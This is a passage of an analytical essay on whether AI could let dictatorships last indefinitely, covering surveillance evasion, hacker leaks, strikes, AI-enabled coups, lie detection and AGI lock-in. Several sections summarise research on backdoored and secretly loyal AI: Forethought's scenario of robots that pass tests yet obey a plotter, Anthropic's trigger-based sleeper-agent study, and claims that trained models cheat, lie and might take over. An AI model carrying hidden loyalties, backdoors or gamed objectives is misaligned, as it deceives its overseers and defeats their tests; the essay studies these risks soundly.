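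A ruler who trusts AI too much could lose control to it. SuperSummary's *Nexus* quotes Harari as saying that dictators are likely "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield". Deccan Herald's review of the book adds that a system powerful enough to control everyone could sometimes act against the autocrat. That would endanger him but wouldn't necessarily free anyone else.

Closed regimes do correct some mistakes. China dropped most of its covid restrictions soon after the protests of 2022. Anastasopoulos and Lian use the term "threshold whiplash" for this pattern, where a government tightens its controls too far and then suddenly loosens them. They present it as a failure of the surveillance state, but it could also be a slow and damaging form of self-correction, and the Communist Party stayed in power.

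The party has survived a far worse failure. In the late 1950s, local officials reported impossibly large harvests, the government took grain from villages as if the reports were true, and tens of millions of people starved.

### Can a ruler survive without knowing?

*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) examines whether ignorance makes a ruler less safe. It begins with Nicolae Ceaușescu, the communist leader of Romania, who addressed a crowd in Bucharest in December 1989, expecting it to cheer him. The crowd jeered, and he was dead within four days.

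In their model, a ruler who hears cheering doesn't know if people mean it, and he has to decide whether to pay the cost of sending out his security forces. The chance that he is really popular is:

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

Here *p* is the chance that he is popular before anyone cheers, and *q* is the chance that people cheer for him even though he is unpopular. More repression raises *q*. Suppose *p* is 30%:

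- In a mild regime, *q* might be 10%. Cheering then raises the chance that he is popular to 81%, and the opposition may well believe it and stay at home.
- In a moderately repressive regime, *q* might be 60%, which gives 42%. The opposition may decide to challenge him. If force is expensive, he may gamble that the cheers are real, as Ceaușescu did.
- In an extremely repressive regime, *q* might be 95%, which gives 31%. The cheers tell him almost nothing, but he already has a large police force on the payroll, so he sends it out anyway and survives.

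Ignorance is therefore most dangerous to moderately repressive rulers. In an earlier version of the paper, Gehlbach and Luo (2022) argue that the dilemma disappears if a ruler can adjust punishment to get exactly as much self-censorship as he wants. Small automatic penalties could bring him closer to that. The 2024 model assumes that force always works, but Ceaușescu's army changed sides the day after his speech.

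On this evidence, false alarms and bad information would make a totalitarian state crueller and poorer, but wouldn't reliably end it. A ruler who can't tell his enemies from everyone else may punish more people, and officials who hide bad news leave the country with bad policies that make it poorer. If Caplan is right, that poverty endangers a regime only while it has richer neighbours.

Bad information matters more over very long periods, because small risks add up. A regime that faced one serious crisis per decade would need to keep its risk of fatally misjudging each one to about 0.1% to have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years. Yet its software may be least accurate during a crisis.

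## What citizens can do when little can be hidden

A ruler who misjudges a crisis loses power only if somebody takes advantage of the mistake. In a closely watched country, citizens can still try to hide their own activities, expose the government's, or refuse to do the work it depends on, and AI affects each of these differently.

### Meeting without leaving a record

The oldest way to keep a conversation private is to talk in person, away from any device. *One pager* (2025), a post on the discussion site LessWrong signed only "Samuel", argues that neither software nor hardware can protect a computer from a state. Samuel trusts only physical defences, such as meeting in person, smashing hard disks and switching off the electricity. The argument is a bit too strong, since updates and Lockdown Mode do stop some attacks, but few dissidents would want to rely on them when their freedom is at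 risk.

Samuel sees a very large difference between 99% surveillance and 100% surveillance. Total surveillance, perhaps through implanted cameras and microphones, might let dictatorships last much longer. Samuel thinks 99% surveillance is more likely, and expects dissidents to accept the social and financial disadvantages of staying in the unmonitored 1%.

One drawback of hiding is that it can attract attention. Suppose a city has a million phones, and the police look for pairs that are switched off on the same evenings. If only 1% of phones are off on a typical evening, two friends who switch theirs off for five weekly meetings will stand out, because coincidence would almost never produce such a pair. If they instead leave their phones switched on at home, they look like people watching television. If half the city's phones stay still on any given evening, about 500 million pairs will be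 still on all five evenings, which is far too many for the police to investigate.

The friends also have to trust each other. If informers were as common as in East Germany, a random group of ten would have an 84% chance of containing none, but a network of a hundred would have an 18% chance. The real odds would be worse, because police send informers to the groups they suspect. Meeting in person therefore suits a small group better than a national movement, unless the movement consists of many small groups that know little about each other.

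People who need to reach the outside world can use Tor, free software that passes internet traffic through three volunteers' computers. The first volunteer can see where the traffic comes from and the last can see where it is going, but neither can see both. Governments respond by blocking Tor, as Russia began to do in 2021, or by punishing what people do with such tools. Since September 2025, Russian courts have been able to fine people for deliberately searching for material that the government calls extremist.

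AI can also weaken this protection without breaking any encryption. Each website sends data in a slightly different pattern of sizes and pauses, and software can learn to recognise these patterns. Dummy traffic makes the patterns harder to recognise, but it uses up mobile data, which is a problem for people on cheap phone plans.

### Fooling the cameras

Barez, Friend and colleagues, in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, an agenda led by Oxford researchers, want AI scientists to put more work into defending citizens. They propose three lines of research:

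- Privacy methods that limit what an AI system can learn about any one person. Differential privacy, for example, adds random noise so that the results barely depend on whether a particular person's record is included.
- Explanations of AI decisions that courts and journalists can check.
- Tools that let people mislead surveillance systems, such as phone software that scrambles faces in real time and wearable patterns that confuse cameras.

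A dictator is unlikely to adopt the privacy methods or let a court examine his software, so these two proposals are mostly useful in countries where somebody can force the government to accept them. A dissident could use the tools that mislead surveillance systems without anyone's permission.

These tools exploit the way facial recognition turns a face into a list of numbers. Small, calculated changes to a picture that people hardly notice can alter those numbers a lot. In 2020 researchers at the University of Chicago released Fawkes, a program that makes such changes to photos before their owner posts them online. Software trained on the changed photos learns the wrong face, and the researchers reported that this protected people at least 95% of the time.

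About a year later, Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that newer recognition software could identify people despite the changes to their photos. Once someone else has copied a photo, its owner can't add better protection to that copy, so a government can keep it and wait for better software.

Ordinary masks have also become less effective against facial recognition. In 2020 the American standards agency NIST tested 89 facial recognition programs on pictures with digitally added masks. The best failed to match about 5% of the masked faces to the right person, and some failed on up to half. By the end of that year, some developers had cut their error rates by as much as a factor of ten.

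Police rarely reveal which software they use, so people can't test a disguise before relying on it. Even a disguise that works on each camera 90% of the time gives someone who passes 20 cameras only a 12% chance of going unrecognized, if each camera is an independent test. With a 99% success rate, the chance is 82%. But cameras that run the same software tend to succeed or fail together, so a disguise might work all day and then stop working everywhere after an update.

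Barez and colleagues acknowledge that updates can break these tools and that app stores might ban them, but argue that even a partial loss of accuracy makes repression more expensive or creates doubt in court. Under a dictator, the argument about expense is stronger than the one about courts. The authorities in Xinjiang, for example, locked people up without having to convince an independent judge. A government can also outlaw hiding, as Hong Kong's did when it banned masks at protests in October 2019.

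### Hacking the secret police

Governments also keep secrets on computers. The Belarusian Cyber Partisans, an anonymous hacker group, formed in 2020 after Alexander Lukashenko claimed a sixth term as president in a disputed election. The authorities had responded to mass protests by arresting more than 35,000 people.

In 2021 the group broke into the Interior Ministry's systems. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that Belarusian journalists confirmed the stolen database was authentic. The ministry blamed the failure of its services that July on an "abnormal heatwave". DW's *Belarus hackers vow to overthrow regime* reports the hackers' claim that the ministry added almost 39,000 people to a database called Street Riots in a single year. The hackers also said they had sabotaged more than 240 surveillance cameras.

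They later used facial recognition against the secret police, still known in Belarus as the KGB. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Claim to Have Infiltrated Belarus’ Main Security Service* describes a 2024 attack in which the group said it downloaded the files of more than 8,600 KGB employees. The group then launched a chatbot that could identify KGB officers from photos, so a protester could upload a picture of an officer who had beaten him and perhaps learn the man's name.

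The impact of the group's attacks is difficult to verify, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Numbers can also grow in the retelling. *In the digital shadows, Belarusian cyber partisans unnerve Lukashenka* (Kirichenko, 2025) quotes the group's spokeswoman as saying that it leaked 40,000 appeals sent through the KGB's website, which affected dozens of foreign agents. A security analyst in the same article describes this as exposing more than 40,000 KGB informants. Writing to the secret police doesn't make someone an informant, so leaks can produce false alarms too.

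The hackers seem aware of this. Charter 97's *"Cyber Partisans" Declassified Nearly 6,500 Names Of KGB Officers And Agents* (2025) reports that the group obtained details of about 2,000 more people who had dealt with the KGB, and tried to leave out those who had only asked about its archives. The group kept that list private because it hoped to get more information from the same source.

The group reportedly had about 30 members in 2022, only a handful of whom did the hacking. That year it also disrupted the railways when Russia was moving military equipment through Belarus. In 2024 it attacked the state fertiliser company Grodno Azot to press for the release of political prisoners. The government later freed some well-known prisoners, but in deals with the United States that eased sanctions. Lukashenko was still in power in 2025. The cybercrime researcher Vasileios Karagiannopoulos tells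 Kirichenko that the group's main achievement has been to put the crisis in Belarus on the international agenda.

AI could make attacks like these much more common. AISI's simulated company networks resemble a ministry's network more than a phone, so the models' successes there are better evidence of a threat to the government's files than to everyone's messages. AI can also help read the files afterwards. At the price used earlier for a city's messages, a model could read 40,000 letters of 750 words each for about $1,100, while one person would need roughly a year.

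The government can also use AI to defend itself. The Cyber Partisans' spokeswoman says Belarus has too few people who can protect its systems, and AI could do some of that work. A ministry can also move its worst secrets onto paper or offline computers. But it can't isolate a nationwide surveillance system this way, because the system has to connect thousands of cameras and police stations, and each connection gives hackers another possible way in.

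### What a leak changes

Leaks have also exposed companies that work for surveillance states. In February 2024, somebody published hundreds of internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor. They included sales material for tools to spy on people abroad and chats in which employees complained about their pay.

A year later the US Justice Department (2025) announced charges against 12 Chinese nationals, including two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. *DoJ Busts Alleged Global Hacking-for-Hire Network* (Jackson, 2025) reports that eight of the others worked for i-Soon and that all 12 were still at large. The European Union has since sanctioned i-Soon and two of its founders, freezing their assets and barring the two men from entering the EU, according to Lupa.cz's *EU uvalila sankce na čínskou firmu a její zakladatele*. It is hard to say how much of this the leak caused,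 because American investigators may have had plenty of evidence without it.

The industry carried on, and in August 2026 American officials said they had disrupted hacking platforms run by another Chinese firm, whose clients included China's army and its main civilian intelligence agency. An analyst quoted in the Indian Express' *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* says the number of companies offering such services has "exploded" over the past decade.

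In September 2025 journalists and rights groups described more than 100,000 leaked documents from Geedge Networks, a company that sells internet filters similar to China's. Its customers included the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. The documents showed how the filters detect tools for getting around censorship, which should help the programmers who design those tools. But public exposure gives a government little reason to switch off a filter it has paid for.

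A leak from a secret police force can do much more where people can act on it. Vladimiro Montesinos, the intelligence chief of Peru's authoritarian president Alberto Fujimori, secretly filmed himself bribing politicians and businessmen. In September 2000 a cable channel broadcast one of the tapes. Fujimori called new elections two days later and had fled to Japan by November. But Peru still had an independent television channel, opposition politicians and elections, none of which a totalitarian government would have allowed.

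### If everyone could watch everyone

Some writers think the answer to surveillance is to let the public use the cameras too. In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of *The Transparent Society* (1998), Brin imagines two cities with cameras on every lamp post. In one, the pictures go only to the police. In the other, anyone can view any camera from a wristwatch, including the cameras inside police headquarters. An officer there who knows that strangers are watching arrests a shoplifter gently. Brin thinks no law can keep the cameras away, so people can choose only who controls them.

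*One pager* predicts that watching the elite would make governments and companies easier for the public to control. It also argues that secrets can't last, because every hack adds to the number of people who know a secret and nothing reduces that number. It says a secret is basically certain to come out once around 50 people know it.

The arithmetic supports this if people leak independently. If each holder has a 5% chance of leaking a secret each year, a secret with one holder lasts 20 years on average, while one with 50 holders has a 92% chance of coming out within a year. But leaks often aren't independent, because people who hold the same secret tend to have the same reasons to keep it. Thousands worked at Bletchley Park, where Britain broke German codes during the Second World War, and the public didn't learn what they had done until the 1970s. The number of holders can also fall as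 people die and officials shred files.

Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, objects that equal knowledge doesn't give people equal power. A police officer who demands your name can look you up in a database or put you on a watch list, but learning his name in return lets you do little to him. Schneier suggests thinking of power as an exponent that determines how much new information is worth. For example, if a citizen has an exponent of 1 and a government has an exponent of 3, doubling the information each has makes it twice as valuable to the citizen and eight times as valuable to the government. The value of the government's information relative to the citizen's therefore quadruples.

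Brin replies in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that secrecy helps the powerful even more. He says free societies limit that advantage by setting elites against each other, such as regulators against business owners, and by letting citizens pool their influence in campaign groups. In Schneier's terms, joining a group raises a citizen's exponent.

In one of Schneier's own examples, Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old whom New York police arrested over a shooting, secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective later denied under oath that the interrogation had taken place. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years in prison instead of 15, and the detective faced perjury charges. The recording mattered because courts and prosecutors were willing to act on it, which a Belarusian who identifies a KGB officer through the chatbot cannot expect.

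*One pager* partly concedes the point. It predicts that truth will thrive only if several parties can defend themselves long enough to persuade others. Its examples of such defenses are nuclear weapons for countries and guns for individuals. The gun example is weak, because someone with a rifle can't hold off a police force for long.

Citizens under a dictator would also struggle to get hold of the cameras. *Petapixel cameras won't exist soon* (2026), another LessWrong post, imagines a world where everyone's life is constantly livestreamed to the public, but points out that governments can ground private drones, shut down high-resolution satellites and restrict sales of the best cameras. Watching from abroad isn't a solution yet either. A reader calculates that a telescope would have to be about 500 metres wide to pick out 3-millimetre details, roughly what facial recognition needs, from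 2,500 kilometres away. Brin's open city is therefore something for people to build while they can still vote, and it offers little to those already living under a dictator.

### Refusing to work

A strike can hurt a ruler even if he has a complete list of the strikers. He needs electricity, food and money, and the people who provide them can stop working. If he jails the engineers at a power station, for example, they still won't be running it.

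In the autumn of 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut production from nearly 6 million barrels a day to a fraction of that, which deprived the Shah of much of his income. In August 1980, strikes across Poland forced the communist government to accept Solidarity, which soon had nearly 10 million members. Even when the secret police identified members, the government had no way to replace so many workers.

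However, too few people may join a strike for it to succeed. After the 2020 election, workers at several Belarusian state factories, including Grodno Azot, went on strike. Managers threatened to dismiss them, police detained organisers, and most of the factories kept running. The government could manage without a few hundred workers at each plant, and everyone else could see what happened to the strikers.

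AI surveillance would make that kind of response easier. Software could identify the workers whom others listen to, and the government could block strikers' bank cards until they returned to work. Workers can resist less openly by doing their jobs slowly or badly, since a manager can't easily tell protest from tiredness. But software that measures each person's output might detect a sudden drop across a whole team. Closer surveillance seems to have reduced this quieter resistance in communist Poland.

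### When rulers no longer need workers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a deeper problem. Governments have looked after their citizens partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. If AI does more of this work, governments will have less reason to keep people educated, healthy and content, and citizens will lose the power to make demands by withdrawing their labour. This can happen without anyone seizing power, as long as governments and companies keep replacing people with cheaper machines, which competition pushes them to do.

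Suppose a ruler gives in once a strike stops 10% of the country's output, and that each worker produces an equal share of the output that still needs people.

| Share of output that needs human workers | Share of workers who have to strike |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | All of them |
| 5% | No strike is big enough |

Long before automation makes strikes useless, it makes them harder to organise, because a larger share of the workforce has to take part. Half the workforce is far harder to organise than a tenth of it, especially if many of the other citizens have no job to walk out of.

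The best reply is that jobs depend on each other. If machines do 95% of the work but a few thousand technicians keep the electricity on, those technicians could stop nearly everything by walking out. The table would then badly understate the workers' power. To be safe from strikes, a ruler would have to automate almost every essential job, including physical repairs in awkward places.

But a few thousand people are much easier to control than millions, which weakens that reply. A ruler can pay them very well, watch them closely and train replacements. In 1981 Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 American air traffic controllers who had gone on strike illegally. Supervisors, military controllers and others who stayed at work kept many planes flying. Well-paid technicians may also have little interest in striking for everyone else. They might still be able to stop the country, but most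 citizens would no longer have that power.

Another reply is that people can keep their rights after they lose their economic power. Pensioners can't go on strike, but democracies still pay their pensions. Norway's government earns a great deal from oil without needing many workers, and the country has remained democratic. This is good evidence that strong institutions can outlast the conditions that created them. It is less reassuring for people under totalitarian rule, who don't have such institutions.

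A strike is most powerful before machines can replace the workers, but the ruler can break any promise he makes to end it. Poland's government suspended Solidarity under martial law less than 16 months after agreeing to accept it, even though it still needed the workers. A ruler who expects to replace his workers within ten years has even less reason to keep his word. Strikers would therefore gain more from free elections or independent courts than from higher wages, which he could cut once he no longer needed their labor.

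## Soldiers, successors and foreign rivals

Soldiers and police can also stop work, which affects a ruler much sooner than a factory strike does. Ceaușescu, Sheikh Hasina and Andry Rajoelina all lost power within days of their soldiers changing sides or refusing to fire.

Watching ordinary citizens does little to protect a dictator from his own officers and officials, his own death or other countries. He has to deal with all of these to get anywhere near permanent rule. In data collected by Frantz and colleagues, protests caused 23% of the falls of authoritarian regimes between 2001 and 2017. If surveillance had prevented all of those falls and changed nothing else, the average yearly risk of collapse would have dropped from 3.7% to about 2.8%, and a regime would have lasted about 35 years on average instead of 27.

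### Officials who can't leak or refuse

Every dictator needs people to carry out his orders. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, Boaz Barak (2026), a computer scientist who works at OpenAI, imagines replacing these people with a "country of IRS agents in a datacenter". If AI systems did the work of the IRS, the American tax agency, its leaders could open investigations into huge numbers of their political enemies, and no employee would leak the plan or refuse to take part. Barak thinks current models can arguably do much of this work already.

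Even a model trained to obey the law might help a president target critics with audits, because it is given only one file at a time and each looks like an ordinary audit. A human auditor who reads the news may notice that all her cases this month are critics of the president.

An illegal plan is less likely to leak when fewer people know about it, so AI doesn't have to replace every official to make exposure much less likely.

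Barak adds that this needs no advances in robotics, because the government already has a monopoly on violence. That seems only partly right, since people fear a tax demand because police will eventually come to the door, and the police are still human. AI could replace the clerks who choose whom to arrest long before it replaces the police.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, looks further ahead, to AI that outperforms the best human experts and robots that can replace soldiers. In one scenario, an army rushes to buy such robots during a crisis with a rival. The makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority, and the robots then obey some illegal orders.

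The report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could cut this to less than $1. At $1 an hour, 100,000 robots working day and night would cost about $900 million a year, which many dictators could afford. But today's robots can't do a soldier's job, and Forethought says its scenarios require AI far beyond what existed when it wrote.

A robot army would also refuse orders differently. When human soldiers are ordered to shoot, some obey and some don't, and the ruler can send in a more reliable unit. Robots running copies of one model would mostly behave alike. If the model has been trained not to fire on unarmed crowds, the ruler may have no unit that will do so, and if it has been trained to obey him, there would be no human soldiers to hesitate. Years before any order to shoot, a few engineers and officials would have made most of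 the choice that human soldiers make in the street.

### Watching the officials who remain

Until AI can replace officials, rulers can use it to watch them. Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that officials have protected democracy by working slowly, leaking information or refusing to cooperate, and that autocrats with AI surveillance will find and remove officials who do this.

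China has tried something like this against corruption. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes Zero Trust, a system that compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 because their own officials objected. A ruler may struggle to impose surveillance on the people he needs to run it, though he would probably insist harder if he were looking for traitors rather than corrupt officials.

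Some governments say they want fewer officials. Gunitsky reports that Russia's digital development minister said AI could replace half of the country's officials, and that the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced a plan for AI agents to take over half of federal government operations within two years. These are ambitions, and ministers have an incentive to appear modern.

### How an automated army could change hands

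Gunitsky, who developed the argument with Bruce Schneier, doubts that automation frees a ruler from depending on people. Engineers have to build, repair and retrain the systems, and the ruler can't judge whether they have done it honestly. The two writers call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes betrayed them. An engineer who had made a deal with a rival general could delay an alert by a few hours or make a camera network fail on an agreed night.

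Russia already treats computer specialists carefully. When they began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government let them put off military service, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. It tried to keep all of them because it couldn't tell which ones it would need later.

Builders could also hide a loyalty inside the AI. Forethought describes a scenario in which a company head orders his AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models help build their successors and pass the loyalty on, until loyal models are running military robots. The robots pass the army's tests and obey the president until the day of the coup.

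In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In some cases it taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. The researchers had planted a simple trigger on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could give a model a plan as complicated as a coup. It does suggest that a ruler who tested the robots himself couldn't be sure they had no such plan.

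Someone with no inside access could try to hack the robot army instead. In an ordinary coup, the plotters have to approach other officers, who might report them. If each colonel has a 10% chance of reporting the plot, approaching ten gives a 65% chance that the ruler hears of it. If one security flaw gives access to every robot, the plotters don't have to approach any colonels. They wouldn't need the whole army either. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else intervened.

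A ruler could protect himself by buying robots from several suppliers, so that no single engineer or flaw could give someone control of enough of them to overthrow him. Dictators have long done the same with people, by setting up rival guards and secret services that watch each other. But the ruler would then have several groups of engineers to fear, and the rival systems might fight one another. Automation seems to make mutiny by ordinary soldiers less likely and capture of the whole army at once more likely. I don't think anyone can say yet which effect is bigger.

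### What Claude Mythos changed

Claude Mythos Preview made a takeover through hacking seem more plausible. Some commentators argued that with a model so good at finding security flaws, a plot would need fewer people. A few conspirators could disrupt communications or payments at a decisive moment without recruiting a team of specialists.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination game among soldiers, much like the one citizens face before an uprising. Most officers want above all to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to make their victory look certain, traditionally by seizing the radio station, as Muammar Gaddafi's officers did in Libya in 1969.

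During the coup attempt in Turkey in July 2016, plotters made a presenter on the state channel announce that the army had taken over. President Erdoğan then appeared on a private channel by video call and asked people to go out into the streets, and the coup had collapsed by the next day. The plotters might have done better if they had been able to silence the private channels and the phone networks for six hours.

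Sceptics reply that hacking rarely decides whether a coup succeeds. Skilled young hackers could already get into critical systems with ordinary tools, and a coup still needs armed people to hold buildings and arrest ministers. This is a good reason to think Mythos changed less than its reputation suggests, at least until armies rely on robots.

Another dispute is over who holds such a model. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access scheme, helped its members protect themselves but also let one company decide whose defences came first. Critics warned that the longer a model stays exclusive, the more reason governments and plotters have to pressure or infiltrate the company that holds it. By one measure the exclusivity was short, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same simulated attack on a company network by May. Having more than one such model makes any single company a less valuable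 target, but it also puts the tools within reach of more plotters.

The countries most at risk of a coup that relies on AI hacking are probably those with weak governments, armies that civilians barely control and a few computer systems that everything depends on. Most totalitarian states firmly control their armies, but a state that puts all its cameras, records and payments into one system creates a target that a small group could use. No publicly known coup has relied on AI hacking so far.

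### Asking generals whether they are loyal

A ruler who still needs human generals wants to know whether any of them are plotting. Many rulers promote mediocre people, who have more reason to stay loyal because their prospects elsewhere are poor, but this weakens their armies and ministries. With a reliable lie detector, a ruler could appoint the most capable general and question him every month about whether he was plotting.

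*Lie detection is best when it's cheap to cooperate*, an essay posted on LessWrong in October 2026, argues that the effects of lie detection depend on "cooperation cost", meaning how much willing participation a test needs. Software that analyses writing or old videos needs almost none, while a brain scan needs someone to turn up and keep still. Powerful people can order others into a scanner and find excuses not to go themselves, so such tests mostly help the powerful. But anyone could run software on a president's speeches. The essay therefore argues that if people develop lie detectors at all, tests that need little cooperation are better and should be widely available.

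That reasoning works best in a democracy, where voters who catch a candidate lying can choose another. A citizen under totalitarian rule could run the software at home and learn that the president lies, but she probably suspected that already. The ruler, meanwhile, can make his officers take any test he likes. The essay accepts that both kinds of test would be equally useful for loyalty purges.

The paper predicts that lie detectors would do little against revolts. People planning one already have to avoid the police, and an officer who sincerely says he would shoot may find that he can't when the moment comes. It predicts a larger effect on coups, since a ruler could ask about existing plots.

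Plotters might also use the tests on each other. A general who hates the ruler doesn't dare say so, because the colleague he tells might report him. If both could prove what they think, they could trust each other and act. But one of them has to suggest the test first, and a general who asks a colleague to prove his disloyalty reveals his own before he knows what the colleague thinks.

In experiments, people judging whether someone is lying are correct about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A program built for *Lie-detection algorithms attract few users but vastly increase accusation rates* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2023) was correct 67% of the time on written statements. *Digital deception detection doesn't work* (The Skeptic, 2026) claims that AI is no better than people at detecting lies.

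At the other extreme, *Lie detection and language models* (Philosophy bear, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reports accuracy of up to 94% when a language model gets enough information. The test used statements from 80 volunteers, who each talked about a person they liked and a person they disliked, once truthfully and once falsely. The model had to work out the speaker's real feelings. Nobody had independently reviewed the result, half of the statements were lies by design, and the volunteers had little to lose. A disloyal general who expects to be shot if he fails the test will have practised, and a loyal one may be just as nervous.

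Suppose a test is equally accurate for plotters and loyal officers in the earlier example of ten plotters among an army's 2,000 senior officers.

| Accuracy of the test | Plotters caught | Loyal officers accused |
|---|---|---|
| 54% (people without help) | 5 | 915 |
| 67% (von Schenk and colleagues) | 7 | 657 |
| 94% (Philosophy bear's best result) | 9 | 119 |
| 99% (imaginary) | 10 | 20 |

Even the 94% test wrongly flags about 13 loyal officers for each plotter it catches. A dictator might accept that, but he would lose many experienced commanders. Stalin's purge of 1937–38 removed three of the Soviet Union's five marshals and thousands of other officers, and his army then performed badly against the much smaller Finland.

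Poor lie detectors can still encourage accusations. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, people without the program accused about 25% of the writers of lying. Those who chose to use it accused 86% of the writers it flagged, although it was wrong a third of the time. An interrogator who accuses the wrong person can blame the program.

There is also demand for these tests in democracies. *Media Monitor* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the Pentagon requested $30.3 million over five years for an improved lie detector that would use AI and take readings without touching the person. At the time, the Pentagon was giving lie detector tests to about 50 officers over leaks to the press. Sternstein (2026), in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, reports that the responsible agency later said its current research used no language models,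 facial analysis or voice analysis. The agency did not address other AI models that, according to its slides, researchers had been developing to find "deceptive speech" patterns. Critics told Sternstein that scanning speech or faces for lies lacks scientific backing and would compound errors.

### A successor who never changes his mind

Even a ruler with loyal generals cannot control what his successor does after he dies. Francisco Franco, the dictator of Spain, chose Prince Juan Carlos as his successor in 1969 and had him swear loyalty to the principles of the regime. After Franco died in November 1975, Juan Carlos became king and supported reform, and Spain held free elections in June 1977.

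*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI could solve this problem. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which here means AI that can do at least the work people can. The report describes how an institution run by such systems could keep the same goals:

1. It stores the goals in digital form, perhaps as a detailed text, a trained AI or even a computer simulation of a particular person's brain. Digital data doesn't fade, and the institution can keep copies in many places.
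2. AI systems do the institution's work, so no new generation of officials with ideas of its own has to take over.
3. When a new question comes up, the institution consults a fresh copy of the original. Many copies check each other's decisions, and it resets any copy that has started to drift.
4. It has enough power to stop outsiders from interfering.

The authors conclude that such an institution could probably last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim that this will become possible, but don't predict that anyone will do it.

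Keeping several copies of an AI can make its goals much more likely to survive. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and every year the copies compare themselves and the majority corrects the rest. With three copies, the chance that most are corrupted in the same year is about 1 in 3,400. With nine, it is about 1 in 82 million, so the goals would have about a 99% chance of surviving for a million years.

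That works only if the copies fail separately. If they share a flaw that has a 0.01% chance per year of misleading all of them at once, the chance that it does so within 10,000 years is 63%, however many copies there are. Such a flaw could be a badly worded instruction that causes no trouble until the world changes. A fresh copy can also be manipulated. If it simulates a ruler who died 300 years ago, it has to be told what has happened since, and whoever writes that briefing can influence its answer. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes having other AI systems write and check the briefing, but those systems would then have to be trusted too.

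So the plan depends on making AI systems pursue the goals someone intended. Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, thinks nobody can do this reliably yet. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that current training produces models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. For example, a model trained to keep the party popular might learn to fake the opinion polls.

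A dictator who wants an immortal AI successor needs researchers to work out how to make AI reliably pursue the goals it is given. If they fail, his AI might pursue something he never wanted, or take power from him while he is still alive. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as quickly and easily as they can. A takeover would end the regime but probably wouldn't free anyone.

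Even if researchers succeed, the ruler's relatives and generals may not want to obey an AI acting on his behalf after he dies, and they may control its power supply. Succession by AI would therefore work only where AI had already replaced most of the people who could switch it off. A regime can't close off one way of falling without closing off the others, so a regime that could last for centuries is much harder to build than one that can break up a protest.

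### One country or the whole world

A totalitarian government that controls only one country still faces foreign rivals. Caplan argues that closed countries fall behind freer ones, which become strong enough to overthrow their governments and meanwhile tempt their officials. In September 1989 Boris Yeltsin, then a rebellious member of the Soviet parliament, visited a supermarket near Houston and later wrote that the full shelves had made him despair for the Soviet people. By the end of 1991 he was governing Russia and the Soviet Union had dissolved.

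There is some evidence that freedom helps growth. The economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated in 2019 that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20% in the long run. A gain of that size wouldn't let one country overwhelm another, but a lasting gap in growth rates would. If a free country's economy grows by 2% a year and a closed one's by 1%, the free economy's size relative to the closed one doubles about every 70 years and grows tenfold in about 230 years.

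Even a much richer rival may not be able to bring down a dictatorship. By South Korea's estimates, its people earn about 30 times as much as North Koreans, yet the Kim family is still in power. North Korea has been testing nuclear weapons since 2006, and its artillery can reach Seoul. A foreign government won't risk millions of its own citizens to free another country's, so a poor dictatorship can deter intervention if it can threaten losses on that scale.

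AI could weaken the pressure from foreign rivals in two further ways. A closed country stagnates partly because its scientists can't speak or travel freely, but AI systems could do research there without those freedoms. Replacing officials with AI would also remove the risk that they lose faith in the regime after seeing, for example, a well-stocked supermarket abroad. If the closed country and its rivals have equally good AI, they may be unable to outgrow or defeat each other.

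Parity isn't guaranteed, though. GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?* reports that Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, worries about AI strengthening autocracies but thinks China may be dangerously overconfident that it can control the technology. A country that holds back its AI out of fear of what it might tell people could fall behind. If the gap grew very large, a rival might learn to track the country's missile launchers or disable its command systems, and its nuclear weapons would stop protecting it.

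Foreigners also gain new power over countries that can't build advanced AI. Gunitsky notes that American companies will operate the giant data centre that the United Arab Emirates is building with OpenAI. In June 2026 an American export order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A ruler whose police depended on such a model could have lost it overnight. He may still prefer foreign engineers to local ones because foreigners have no family ties to rival factions, which is also why Gulf monarchs hire foreign soldiers. He could also download an open-weight model, which nobody abroad can switch off, but it would be some months behind the most advanced models.

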